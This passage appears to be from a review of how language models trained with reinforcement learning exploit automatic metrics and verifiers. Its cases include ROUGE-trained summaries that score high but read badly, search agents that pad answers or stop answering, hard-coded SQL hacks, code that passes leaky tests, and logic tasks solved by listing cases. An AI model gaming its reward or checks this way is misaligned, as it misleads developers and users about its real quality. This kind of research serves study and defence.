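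*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports an experiment that included human ratings. Google's researchers first trained their system to predict the words of human translations, then refined it with reinforcement learning. BLEU suits whole test sets better than single sentences, so they used a similar score, GLEU, as the reward. GLEU pools all *n*-grams of one to four words, computes precision and recall, and takes the smaller of the two. The researchers kept a small weight on the word-prediction loss and stopped when BLEU on a development set no longer improved. The reward and test score were therefore "related" in Pombal and colleagues' sense, though not identical.

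For English to French, refinement raised the average BLEU of single models from 38.95 to 39.92, and that of a combination of eight models from 40.35 to 41.16. Bilingual raters then scored the combined models' translations of 500 sentences from 0 to 6:

| System | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
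| Neural system after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

Moving from the phrase-based to the neural system raised BLEU by 3.35 points and the human rating by 0.59. At the same rate, the further 0.81 points of BLEU from reinforcement learning would have raised the rating by about 0.14, but it did not rise. Google's researchers offered three possible reasons: the sample was small, the BLEU gain may have been too slight for raters to notice, and BLEU may not match what people value in a translation. The experiment cannot distinguish between these, so it is only weak evidence of overfitting to the metric. The researchers still left reinforcement learning out of their tests on production data because the results "cast doubt on whether RL improves the real translation quality".

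Their decoding experiments suggest that the system may have learned partly to correct for length and for skipped source words. With the simplest method of choosing a translation, reinforcement learning raised development-set BLEU from 30.3 to 32.0. After the researchers added hand-tuned corrections for both problems, reinforcement learning raised the score only from 31.4 to 32.2. The corrections alone had raised BLEU by 1.1 points without further training, about two thirds of the 1.7-point gain from reinforcement learning with the simplest method.

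For English to German, BLEU rose by about 0.4 points on the development set but fell from 24.67 to 24.60 on the test set. This looks like ordinary overfitting or chance, and testing on new sentences was enough to reveal it. The French gain, however, held up on new sentences, and only the human raters cast doubt on it.

### Summaries that scored higher and read worse

In summarisation the gap between score and quality was much larger. Paulus and colleagues used CNN and Daily Mail articles, with the news sites' own highlights as reference summaries. They first trained a version of their model to predict the words of the references. They then trained two more versions from that one. The first used ROUGE-L as its only reward, following the method of Rennie and colleagues, and the second used a weighted sum of that reward and the word-prediction loss.

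They then drew 100 test articles at random. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw each article with the reference and the models' summaries side by side, without knowing which was which. Five raters scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article).

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
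|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on ROUGE had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but the lowest ratings for readability and relevance. Compared with the word-prediction model, it scored 3.59 points higher on ROUGE-L and 2.58 points lower on readability. Its most common fault was a run of short, broken sentences near the end, as in the racing summary. ROUGE-2 also rose, so checking that score would not have revealed the problem. Mixing in the ordinary language-model loss gave smaller gains on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L but the best readability and relevance.

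The paper's abstract shows how easily the shared score can mislead. It reports a ROUGE-1 of 41.16 for "our model" and then says that human evaluation found the model's summaries to be of higher quality. These results come from different versions of the model, since the one that scored 41.16 received the worst human ratings and the one that people rated best scored 39.87.

Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. The summaries then almost always ran to the maximum length, and many stopped mid-sentence. This fits the F1 rule, if the reward was the same F1 that they reported. At a ROUGE-2 of about 0.16, an extra word pair raises the score on average whenever its chance of matching is above 8%, so the reward does little to discourage longer summaries.

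*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment with a different summariser and adds two measures that do not count overlap with a reference summary. The researchers made a question by hiding a name in a sentence from the article. They then gave the summary to a question-answering model and checked whether the model could supply the name. One measure is the F1 score of the model's answers, and the other is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Three English speakers also rated the summaries of 50 test articles.

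| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | QA F1 | QA confidence | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.24 | 17.78 | 37.44 | 14.91 | 40.12 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 45.62 | 16.30 | 41.60 | 13.64 | 37.90 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| ROUGE-L and both QA measures | 42.71 | 17.81 | 37.94 | 15.19 | 41.39 | 6.96 | 6.21 |

When ROUGE-L was the reward, ROUGE-2 and both question-answering measures fell. These drops correctly showed that the summaries had got worse, but greatly understated the damage. Readability fell by 70% of its starting value and QA confidence by only about 6%, presumably because a question-answering model can still pick a name out of badly broken text. The summaries tended to start sensibly and become nonsensical as they grew longer.

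The last row uses a weighted sum of ROUGE-L and the two QA measures as the reward, with weights fitted to the human ratings from the 2017 experiment. Because the QA measures were part of the reward, their rise is not independent evidence. Independent human ratings of this model's summaries show better relevance and no significant change in readability. Scialom and colleagues also state that all their reinforcement-learning runs kept some word-prediction loss, including the one whose readability fell sharply, so keeping that loss does not guarantee readable summaries.

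Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, compared ROUGE with a reward model they had trained on human ratings. They took an existing summariser, in which one component selects sentences and another rewrites them, and changed only the reward for the selecting component. With ROUGE as the reward, ROUGE-L was 38.5 and the average human rating was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 3. With the learned reward, ROUGE-L fell to 37.5 and the rating rose to 2.20. The learned-reward summary was rated higher for 75% of the documents and the ROUGE summary for 15%. The test covered only 20 documents and three raters, but the difference was statistically significant.

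Böhm and colleagues also had five people rate three systems that copy whole sentences, using 30 articles. ROUGE-1 ranked the systems in exactly the reverse of the human order:

| System | ROUGE-1 | Human rating (1–3) | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExtAbsRL (ROUGE reward) | 41.5 | 1.66 | 94.5 |
| Refresh (ROUGE reward) | 40.0 | 2.27 | 83.4 |
| NeuralTD (learned reward) | 39.6 | 2.52 | 85.6 |

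These systems differ in design as well as in reward, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the reward itself. The top scorer's extra ROUGE may come partly from length. It wrote the longest summaries, and the raters disliked the repetition in four of its 30.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE with learned reward models as scores for best-of-*n* selection. The researchers generated up to 2,048 summaries of a Reddit post from one model and selected the one with the highest score. Human labellers then compared the selected summaries with reference summaries. As the number of candidates grew, quality under ROUGE peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, than under any of the learned rewards, even though the selection process did not train the model. When the team optimised a policy too hard against an early version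 of the learned reward, its scores also ran opposite to human preferences.

### Agreement with people before and after training

Researchers had accepted BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr because their scores agreed with human judgement. Papineni treats a metric as a predictor of that judgement and holds that "the higher its correlation with human judgment, the better the metric is". Vedantam and colleagues report that CIDEr captured human consensus better than earlier metrics on sentences from various sources.

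A new metric's correlation with human judgement is measured on outputs from systems that have not trained on it. The correlation may not hold after reinforcement learning, which changes those outputs. Before 2016, nearly all neural text generators learned by predicting the words of human texts, which kept their output fairly fluent. Among such summaries, more overlap with the reference often meant better content. ROUGE was seldom used to compare fluent summaries with broken ones, and it measures fluency only through short word sequences. Once ROUGE replaced word prediction as the training signal, little in the training kept sentences well formed.

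Böhm and colleagues note that ROUGE ranks whole systems reliably when its scores are averaged over many articles. Reinforcement learning, however, compares individual summaries of the same article. To test how well ROUGE does that, they used an existing set of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 articles: four from automatic systems and one written by a person. Five crowd workers had rated the quality of each summary. ROUGE-L had a rank correlation of only 0.27 with the ratings, and ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 had similar correlations.

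They also counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and it was one of the best two in its set of five. Only 39% of the summaries that ROUGE-L identified as good met that standard. At most two in five summaries could qualify, barring ties, so random picks might have done nearly as well. Averaging over thousands of articles hides errors of this size when researchers compare systems, but a policy trained on the metric can learn to exploit any error that recurs.

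Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE gave the higher score to the summary labellers preferred about 57% of the time when the summaries came from models trained only to imitate human ones. The rate fell to about 50%, no better than chance, when the summaries came from a model trained on human feedback. Some of the decline reflects harder comparisons, because agreement between labellers also fell, from 71% to 60%. But the learned reward model still agreed with labellers on 62% of these harder pairs.

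That model had never trained on ROUGE, so a metric can stop being a useful guide simply because systems have changed since researchers validated it. On the Reddit posts, people preferred the summaries from the models trained on human feedback, although those models scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the imitation-trained models.

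## Answer-matching scores in question answering and search agents

A search agent is a language model that can search for information before it answers. In Search-R1, a 2025 design that several later experiments copy, the model writes a query between two markers. The program running the model pauses it, fetches a few passages, often from a copy of Wikipedia, and adds them to the text. The model reads them and either searches again or writes a short answer between another pair of markers. A scorer compares this answer with the reference answer, and the resulting score is the reward for the whole sequence, including the queries. The training update leaves out the retrieved passages because the model did not write them.

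Developers mostly use one of three matching rules: exact match, token F1, or cover match. Exact match and token F1 work as they do in ordinary question answering. Cover match gives a score of 1 if the reference answer appears anywhere in the model's answer and 0 otherwise.

*R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about when the last king from Britain's House of Hanover died. The reference answer is "20 June 1837", but one of the paper's models answered "29 January 1820", the date an earlier king died. The table shows scores for these two answers and some other possible ones.

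| Answer | Exact match | Cover match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20 June 1837" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "June 1837" | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| "He died on 20 June 1837" | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "20 June 1837 or 29 January 1820" | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| "29 January 1820" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under cover match, extra words never lower the score, so a policy can gain by listing every date it finds. Under exact match, a list or a full sentence scores zero, so a policy does best by stating its most likely guess in the most likely wording. Under F1, an answer with a few extra words still earns credit, an incomplete date earns most of the credit, and giving two candidates can score better than giving one, as in the Vienna and Prague example.

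All three rules score a missing answer 0, the same as a wrong one. An agent that doesn't know the answer should therefore guess, because a guess might earn points. None of these scores reflects the preference of a user who would rather hear "I don't know" than a wrong date.

How good an agent looks also depends on the scoring rule. On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one article, Song and colleagues' main agent scored 58.0 on exact match, 65.4 on cover match and 71.9 on F1. It scored 75.0 when GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was correct.

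### How much F1 depends on length

If an answer of *n* words contains all *r* words of the reference, its F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{n+r}.$$

With a one-word reference, the bare word scores 1.00, a correct three-word answer 0.50 and a correct ten-word answer 0.18.

Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, measured this effect on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long personal conversations. They kept the model fixed, giving GPT-4o-mini the full conversation each time, and changed only the prompt that asks for the answer. A prompt from an earlier paper on memory systems gave an F1 of 18.7, the benchmark's own prompt gave 36.1, and a prompt for terse answers gave 52.9. Their example is a question whose reference is "Sweden": the bare word scores 1.00, and "The country is Sweden" scores 0.40. (Scoring code that removes articles, as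 SQuAD's does, would give 0.50.)

Wordiness probably accounts for most of the 34-point difference, since the model and the conversations were the same for all three prompts. Chen and colleagues attribute the whole difference to wordiness, but a prompt could also change how often the model is right, and they give no separate accuracy figures for the three prompts.

Reinforcement learning on F1 could produce much of this gain by itself, and the higher score could be mistaken for better memory. The gain would be smaller on benchmarks where the model already answers in a few words.

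One alternative to matching words is to have a language model judge the answers. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Gemini-2.5-Flash scores the test by deciding whether each answer agrees with the reference. The experimenters first trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent on F1. When they replaced the F1 reward with verdicts from a cheaper model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, the test results improved substantially, which suggests that F1 had been a poor guide to correctness. However, the two judges agreed on 97.62% of answers, so the change also made the reward almost identical to the test score, and some of the improvement could come from mistakes that both judges make. The experimenters checked 100 test verdicts by hand and mostly agreed with them, which makes widespread shared mistakes less likely.

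### An agent that did worse on its own reward

*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* compares F1 and exact match as rewards and tests every agent on both. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on questions from two datasets and tested them on seven. They used PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO that compares each reward with a second network's prediction. They also tried a modified reward called F1+.

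| Model | Reward | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 |
| 7B | Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 |
| 7B | F1+ | 0.429 | 0.525 |
| 3B | F1 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| 3B | Exact match | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| 3B | F1+ | 0.321 | 0.400 |

In Rennie and colleagues' captioning experiment, the model trained on each metric scored highest on that metric. Here, however, the 7B agent trained on F1 scored 0.025 lower on F1 than the 7B agent trained on exact match. The two 3B agents had nearly equal F1 scores.

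In the first 250 steps, while training was still stable, answers were 18% longer on average under the F1 reward than under exact match. The bigger problem was a series of sharp drops in the training score. Each time, the agent largely stopped answering questions, while its accuracy on those it did answer stayed fairly steady.

The experimenters argue that the policy learns to give no answer because doing so is simpler and earns the same 0 as a wrong answer. This can only be part of the reason. Under F1, giving no answer never earns more than giving one. Exact match also gives 0 in both cases, yet the agent trained on it with the same prompt did better. The behaviour also appeared without F1. In the same project, an agent trained on exact match with a different prompt, which told it to reason in writing whenever it received new information, ended up refusing to answer too.

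This failure differs from overfitting to the reward metric because F1, the shared score, fell along with the quality of the work. A developer watching only F1 would have noticed the failure.

The F1+ reward adds two penalties:

$$R_{\mathrm{F1+}} = R_{\mathrm{F1}} - 0.1\,\mathbb{I}[\text{no search}] - 0.1\,\mathbb{I}[\text{no answer}]$$

Each indicator 𝕀 is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer with no matching words still earns 0 if the model searched, but giving no answer earns −0.1 after a search and −0.2 without one. With these penalties, both models kept answering and beat their exact-match counterparts on both metrics.

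Some of that lead may not reflect better answers. On the 7B model, F1+ beats exact-match training by 0.029 on F1 but by only 0.007 on exact match. The other 0.022 is extra partial credit, which could come from acceptable rewordings, near misses or padding. On the 3B model, the lead is 0.048 on F1 and 0.024 on exact match, so half of it remains on exact match. For comparison, changing the 7B agent's prompt without changing the reward had raised exact match from 0.403 to 0.422.

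A policy can also game F1+ by running a pointless search to avoid the penalty for not searching, or by guessing to avoid the penalty for not answering. The experimenters acknowledge that forcing actions carries this kind of risk, though they report only benefits.

### Why other experiments favour F1

Song and colleagues reached the opposite ranking with a Qwen2.5 model of the same size. They trained it with each of the three matching rules and tested it on HotpotQA and two similar benchmarks, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle. The averages across the three were:

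| Reward | Exact match | Cover match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 36.3 | 39.7 | 44.2 |
| Cover match | 50.5 | 59.5 | 63.2 |
| F1 | 53.0 | 60.6 | 64.4 |

The paper ranks the rewards by cover match, which favours long answers. The F1-trained agent leads on every metric, though, so this bias doesn't explain the result. The paper attributes it to exact match being too strict for open-ended questions.

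The exact-match agent's gap to the F1-trained agent varies widely by dataset. On HotpotQA, it scored 55.0 on exact match, only 3 points behind. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it scored 29.0 against 55.4. Its cover-match score there was also 29.0 and its F1 was 30.0, so nearly every answer either matched the reference exactly or shared no words with it. Frequent failures to answer or many one-word guesses would produce this pattern.

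The rewards also differ from those in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* in ways that their names don't show. Song and colleagues began with a short training stage that rewarded the agent for searching. They also subtracted 2 from the reward for a badly formatted output, and their format rules require a final answer between markers. Their "F1" reward therefore discouraged the agent from failing to answer, as F1+ does. On this reading, the two papers' results agree that F1 beats exact match once failing to answer is penalized.

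The two rewards compared in *R1-Searcher* also differed in scale. The exact-match reward was 1 for a match and −1 for a miss, a range of 2, while F1 scores range from 0 to 1. Switching between them therefore changed both the matching rule and how much the answer counted relative to the format penalty.

*ZEROSEARCH* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that in preliminary experiments with an "exact match" reward, the agent wrote excessively long answers to improve its chance of including the right one. Strict exact match can't encourage this, because it gives no reward to padded answers. Song and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they used cover match, which rewards any answer that contains the reference. Their agent wrote long answers that included the reference among irrelevant material.

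Sun and colleagues give a strict definition of exact match for their final tests but no formula for the preliminary reward. That reward was most likely cover match, which checks only whether the answer contains the reference. If so, their result is evidence against cover match and doesn't show whether F1 is better than exact match.

They switched to F1 and added no reward for correct format, because the model produced well-formed outputs without one. They then successfully trained 3B agents with PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE. So F1 without a penalty for not answering does not always lead to collapse, even under PPO.

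### Rare exact matches and a generous floor

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, compared three rewards on a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. They used GRPO to train it on MuSiQue, a set of questions that need two to four linked facts. The rewards were exact match, F1, and F1 with a floor, under which a well-formed answer with no matching words earned 0.1 instead of 0. They trained the model with each reward using three random seeds and tested the resulting agents on 51,713 questions from seven benchmarks.

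Tuning the prompt before training raised the untrained model's exact-match score to 0.092. Replacing a verbose default with a minimal message multiplied the score by 6.6, and choosing the best of 12 variants multiplied it by about another 1.7. The best trained agent reached 0.352. If training had started from the default prompt, the gain would have looked far larger, although a better prompt could have produced much of it without training.

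All nine runs reached step 180. Averaging each run's best checkpoint up to that point gives exact-match scores of 0.271 for the exact-match reward, 0.305 for F1 and 0.307 for F1 with the floor. The exact-match reward came last with every seed, and its average was also the lowest on F1 and cover match. If the rewards made no difference, a reward named in advance would have a 1/27 (3.7%) chance of coming last with all three seeds. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because the researchers had not registered their prediction and used the test questions to choose the checkpoints. One exact-match run also recovered later, reaching 0.318 and overtaking the floored run with the same seed.

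Jayadas and colleagues suggest that exact match gave GRPO too little to learn from. At the first measurement, fewer than 5% of training answers were exact matches, and GRPO sampled five outputs per question. At that rate, more than three quarters of the groups would contain no match, so every advantage in them would be zero. F1 can still rank those outputs by partial overlap. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not record how much rewards varied within groups or test larger groups, which would contain a match more often.

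Failure to finish was again a large part of the problem. On multi-step questions, the exact-match agents failed to reach a final answer 22.8% of the time, compared with 12.7% for F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the floor. All the agents were most accurate when they finished after two searches. In those cases, the exact-match agents scored slightly higher than the others, at 0.386 against 0.378 and 0.341.

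In this experiment the exact-match agents left questions unanswered, whereas in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* the F1-trained agent did. The two papers' results may therefore differ more in which training runs stopped producing answers than in what partial credit teaches. Jayadas and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and say that nobody yet knows what triggers the failure.

Their training logs also show how a reward can rise without more correct answers. These are the highest values that each reward's run reached with one of the seeds:

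| Reward | Training reward | Exact-match rate in training |
|---|---|---|
| F1 with floor | 0.358 | 20.5% |
| F1 | 0.314 | 21.9% |
| Exact match | 0.216 | 21.6% |

The run with the highest reward had the lowest exact-match rate, because the floor rewards well-formed wrong answers and F1 rewards partial ones. The differences in exact-match rate are small and come from a single seed. But at the first measurement, the rewards were already far apart (0.113, 0.072 and 0.045) while all three agents had exact-match rates between 4.5% and 4.8%. The training rewards therefore gave almost no information about which agent was most often right. The floor may still have helped training, since with the other two seeds the floored agent had the best exact-match score on the test questions.

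### Better F1 without better searching

A correct answer doesn't prove that an agent found it by searching. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter search agent, at first rewarding only correct answers. Its scores levelled off below those of a published 3-billion-parameter agent. Verma then switched the reward to F1 and made some changes to GRPO. The scores rose somewhat, but Verma writes that "you can climb F1 with better guessing," and the agent still answered from memory when it should have searched, or searched and ignored the results.

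Verma also describes two versions of the agent with the same exact-match score, one that answered from the passages it retrieved and one that ignored the search tool and relied on memory. If the benchmark is supposed to measure research skill, the second agent's score overstates that skill, and the agent will probably do badly on facts that were not in its training data. But a remembered answer is as good as a retrieved one if the aim is to answer these particular questions.

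Verma next tried to reward good searching directly. The new reward added a bonus to F1 when words in the answer appeared in the retrieved passages, and subtracted penalties for frequent searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. The bonus and penalties applied whether or not the answer was right. By step 1,000 the training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact match on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%.

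F1 was only one of five parts of this reward, so the episode is weak evidence about F1 itself. The measurements are also uncertain. Two evaluations of another version of the agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma has not resolved this discrepancy, which is larger than the 6.9-point fall.

With F1 as the only reward, a later run collapsed by about step 600 and made many redundant searches. Verma got better results by keeping the other four parts of the reward but multiplying them by F1·σ(F1), where σ is the logistic function. This factor is 0.73 when the answer matches the reference perfectly and 0 when they share no words, in which case good search habits are not rewarded. But like F1, the factor gives substantial credit to a wrong answer that shares most of its words with the reference. If the reference is "14 March 1879", the answer "14 March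 1880" would get a factor of 0.44, three fifths of the value for a perfect answer.

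## Programs that check SQL, code and logical rules

When the output is a database query, a program or a logical rule, a verifier can run it and check the result instead of comparing its wording with a reference. Two queries written very differently both pass if they return the right rows, so most of the problems with padding and rewording disappear.

A verifier checks an output only on the cases it has, so it can accept an output that is right on all of them but wrong in general. In reinforcement learning, this false accept earns the same reward as a correct output.

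### A wrong query with the right answer

Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*, trained a model to answer questions about a shop's records by writing queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. One question asked how many distinct customers had bought a grocery product in 2025. The model's query counted orders instead of customers. In the database it was using, every buyer had placed one order, so both counts were 10 and the query earned the full reward. In a hidden copy with different data, ten customers had placed one order each and two more had placed five between them, so the query returned 15 when the right answer was 12.

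Let *C*ₖ be 1 if the model's query and the reference query return the same rows on database *k*, and 0 if they don't. The original database is number 0. The usual reward checks only that one:

$$R_{\text{single}} = C_0$$

Rai and colleagues added *K* hidden copies, nearly always two, and required a match on every database:

$$R_{\text{hidden}} = \prod_{k=0}^{K} C_k$$

Their main training runs used a softer version, which gives partial reward for matching some of the copies:

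$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{C_0\,(C_1+\dots+C_K)}{K}$$

The model could explore the original database before answering but never had access to the copies. A program made each copy by editing the part of the data that the question was about, for example by adding customers, repeat orders, cancellations or refunds. Some edits changed the correct answer, which exposes a query that hard-codes the old answer. Others kept the correct answer the same but added rows that a query with a particular kind of bug would miscount.

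Before training, the researchers scored a fixed set of queries for 1,302 questions. The set included correct queries, queries with realistic bugs, and "hacks" written to earn the reward without computing the answer.

| Type of query | Number | Full reward, original database only | Full reward, with hidden copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,847 | 100% | 100% |
| Realistic bugs | 1,814 | 29.5% | 16.8% |
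| Constructed hacks | 2,839 | 54.1% | 1.9% |

The stricter reward reduced false accepts without rejecting any of the 2,847 correct queries. The 54.1% of hacked queries that passed on the original database mostly reflects which hacks the researchers chose to include. All 1,302 queries that contained the answer as a constant passed, as did all 235 that picked out specific row numbers, while all 1,302 that returned nothing failed. With the hidden copies, only 54 of the row-number queries still earned full reward.

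The result for realistic bugs is less impressive, because the 43% cut fell short of the 50% target Rai and colleagues had set in advance. They had picked the copies at random, and these often contained nothing that would trigger the bug. For example, queries that ignored refunds still passed 37.7% of the time, down from 54.5%. When they chose copies to suit the bugs in the collection, only 1.5% of buggy queries earned full reward, but a developer would not normally know the bugs beforehand.

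A larger database also prevents many accidental matches. The share of bugs that passed fell from 29.2% with 50 customers to 0.8% with 500. But no single database of any size can expose a query that contains its answer as a constant. A single database with 150 customers, the same total as the original and two copies, let through 7.8% of the bugs and every constant and row-number hack.

Lucky matches also occur outside this synthetic shop. Spider is a public benchmark of questions about many databases. For eight published systems, between 8.1% and 14.9% of the answers that passed on Spider's original databases failed on at least one additional test database. These figures are upper limits on the rate of lucky matches, because some failures come from ties or ambiguous reference queries.

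### A stricter reward that didn't train a better model

Rai and colleagues then trained two versions of a 3.35-billion-parameter model that differed only in whether the reward was *R*_single or *R*_mean. The model first learned from scripted examples, then trained with GRPO for 60 steps, writing six queries per question. The test used 331 questions of types absent from training. A query counted as verified if it matched on the original database and on four new copies from a different generator.

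| Random seed | Trained on original database only | Trained with hidden copies | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7% | 9.0% | −3.7 |
| 1 | 7.6% | 8.8% | +1.2 |
| 2 | 14.7% | 7.6% | −7.2 |
| All three | 11.7% | 8.4% | −3.2 |

(The researchers computed the differences before rounding.) The model had scored 9.4% before reinforcement learning, so training with the hidden copies produced no improvement. It is less clear that this reward is worse, because the sign of the difference changed between seeds and a 95% interval that treats each seed as one observation runs from −13.7 to +7.3 points. Each seed's result looks much more certain on its own because it includes more than 2,600 sampled answers, so a team that ran only one seed could have reported a difference in either direction with apparent confidence.

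On Spider, the average difference was in the opposite direction. Models trained with hidden copies got 29.3% right on the additional test databases, against 27.8% for models trained on the original database, a difference of 1.6 points before rounding. The differences by seed were +1.9, −0.5 and +3.3, and the seed-level interval runs from −3.2 to +6.4. The researchers had not planned this comparison. The model scored 29.1% before reinforcement learning, so most of the gap comes from the models trained on the original database getting worse.

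The effect was probably weak because the two rewards were nearly always the same. In every run, 84–88% of the training queries passed on the original database and only 5–8% of those passes were lucky, so the rewards disagreed on about 5–7% of outputs. GRPO can learn only from groups that contain unequal rewards. In one run with hidden copies, 28 of the 240 groups did, compared with 26 if the same queries had been scored on the original database alone.

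The test scores show how a metric can be badly wrong without any overfitting to it. In the seed 0 run that used only the original database, the score on that database rose from 14.5% to 17.8%. The verified score rose from 9.4% to 12.7%, also by 3.3 points. The single-database score overstated accuracy by about five points both before and after training. In terms of the earlier decomposition, the error *B* was large but Δ*B* was about zero. (The verified score is itself lenient, since its copies caught only 54 of 103 bugs that the original database missed.)

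Rai and colleagues got a different result on difficult questions. For a second pair of runs, they selected 36 training questions on which 89% of the starting model's passes were lucky. With the original database as the reward, the share of outputs that passed on that database but failed on a hidden copy rose from 58.8% to 72.9% during training. With the strict hidden-copy reward, it stayed at about 53%. This looks like the beginning of overfitting to the reward metric, which the stricter reward apparently prevented. But the model trained on the stricter reward did no better on the test questions, with 6.3% verified against 7.1%. They ran only one seed for each reward.

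Hidden copies also can't detect a flaw that never changes the result. *Reward Blindness* (Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a query that counts female students correctly but brings in an unnecessary table of courses, which makes it slower and more likely to break if the database changes. In the paper's simulation of GRPO, which involved no language model, such flaws were still at their initial rate of 20% after 2,000 steps, while errors that usually changed the result fell from 30% to 0.4%. This outcome follows almost directly from the simulation's assumptions, but it illustrates that a developer may want more from a query than the right rows.

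### Training on leaky tests

For code, the verifier usually runs a suite of tests, each with an input and an expected result. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports an attack on 100 of the 642 tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, a benchmark of software repairs. The attack produced a wrong solution that passed the tests for 23 of those tasks. The audit also found 9 such tasks among 112 in another benchmark, DeepSWE 1.1. In one of these, the program was supposed to encode data so that it could be decoded later, but the passing solution kept a vital index in memory, so decoding worked only in the process that had done the encoding.

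An attack can show that a false accept exists, but a policy may never produce it during training, or training may not favor it. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested what happens when a model trains on a leaky suite. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. One group of runs was rewarded for passing MBPP's original tests, about three per task. The other was rewarded for passing a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task from MBPP+, an extension of the benchmark. Each group had five seeds and 400 steps of GRPO, and the groups differed only in their tests. Zhang then scored both groups on 292 new tasks using the larger kind of test suite.

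The group with the leaky tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training but was only 0.20 points behind on the new tasks, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 points behind. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a loss below 1.5 points, and the result is well inside that limit. Both groups improved on their starting model, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the new MBPP tasks. Two other small models gave the same overall result. If anything, the final test should have favoured the group trained on the larger suites, because the same kind of suite had supplied its reward.

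The extra 8.37 points therefore came from easier marking. As in the main SQL runs, the error was there from the start and did not grow. Among outputs that earned the leaky reward, the share that failed the larger suite was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no clear trend. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs. The policy also had no single trick to repeat: in the largest persistent source of false accepts, all 55 of the programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different. (Coding agents that can see their tests have more direct ways to pass them.)

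A program can fail the larger suite and still be correct. Zhang examined all 2,821 outputs from the main model that earned the reward but failed the larger suite, and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. In other cases the extra tests were defective, used inputs that the task did not allow, or timed out. An earlier version of the classification put the share at 68.84%. Counting every failure as a bug would have roughly doubled the number of outputs judged wrong, so a stricter metric also needs checking.

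Zhang could predict before training which tasks would have false accepts. For each task, Zhang sampled 16 outputs from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. This leakiness score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false accepts among rewarded outputs during training. On the tasks it flagged as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded outputs were false accepts, compared with 2.1% on the rest. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) takes a related approach, searching the verifier itself for bugs before training.

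The null result is limited because the experiment could not reliably detect losses between 0.2 and 1.5 points, and all the models were small and the tasks short. Zhang extended training to 800 steps with the two other models and again found no growth in false accepts, although only one of those tests was sensitive enough to be convincing. On new tasks that the leakiness score had flagged, the leaky group ended 1.60 points behind, a hint of damage, but in a second model the leaky group ended ahead.

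### Listing the cases instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) found a verifier error that grew during training. In its tasks, the model is given descriptions of several trains, told which ones are heading east, and has to write a short logical rule that explains the pattern. For example, if train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a valid rule is "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car".

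A verifier can check a rule that predicts whether trains are eastbound or westbound by applying it to the trains and comparing the results with the correct directions. But an output that lists the answers, "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound", also passes. Some models wrote the list in the form of a rule by referring to individual cars by name.

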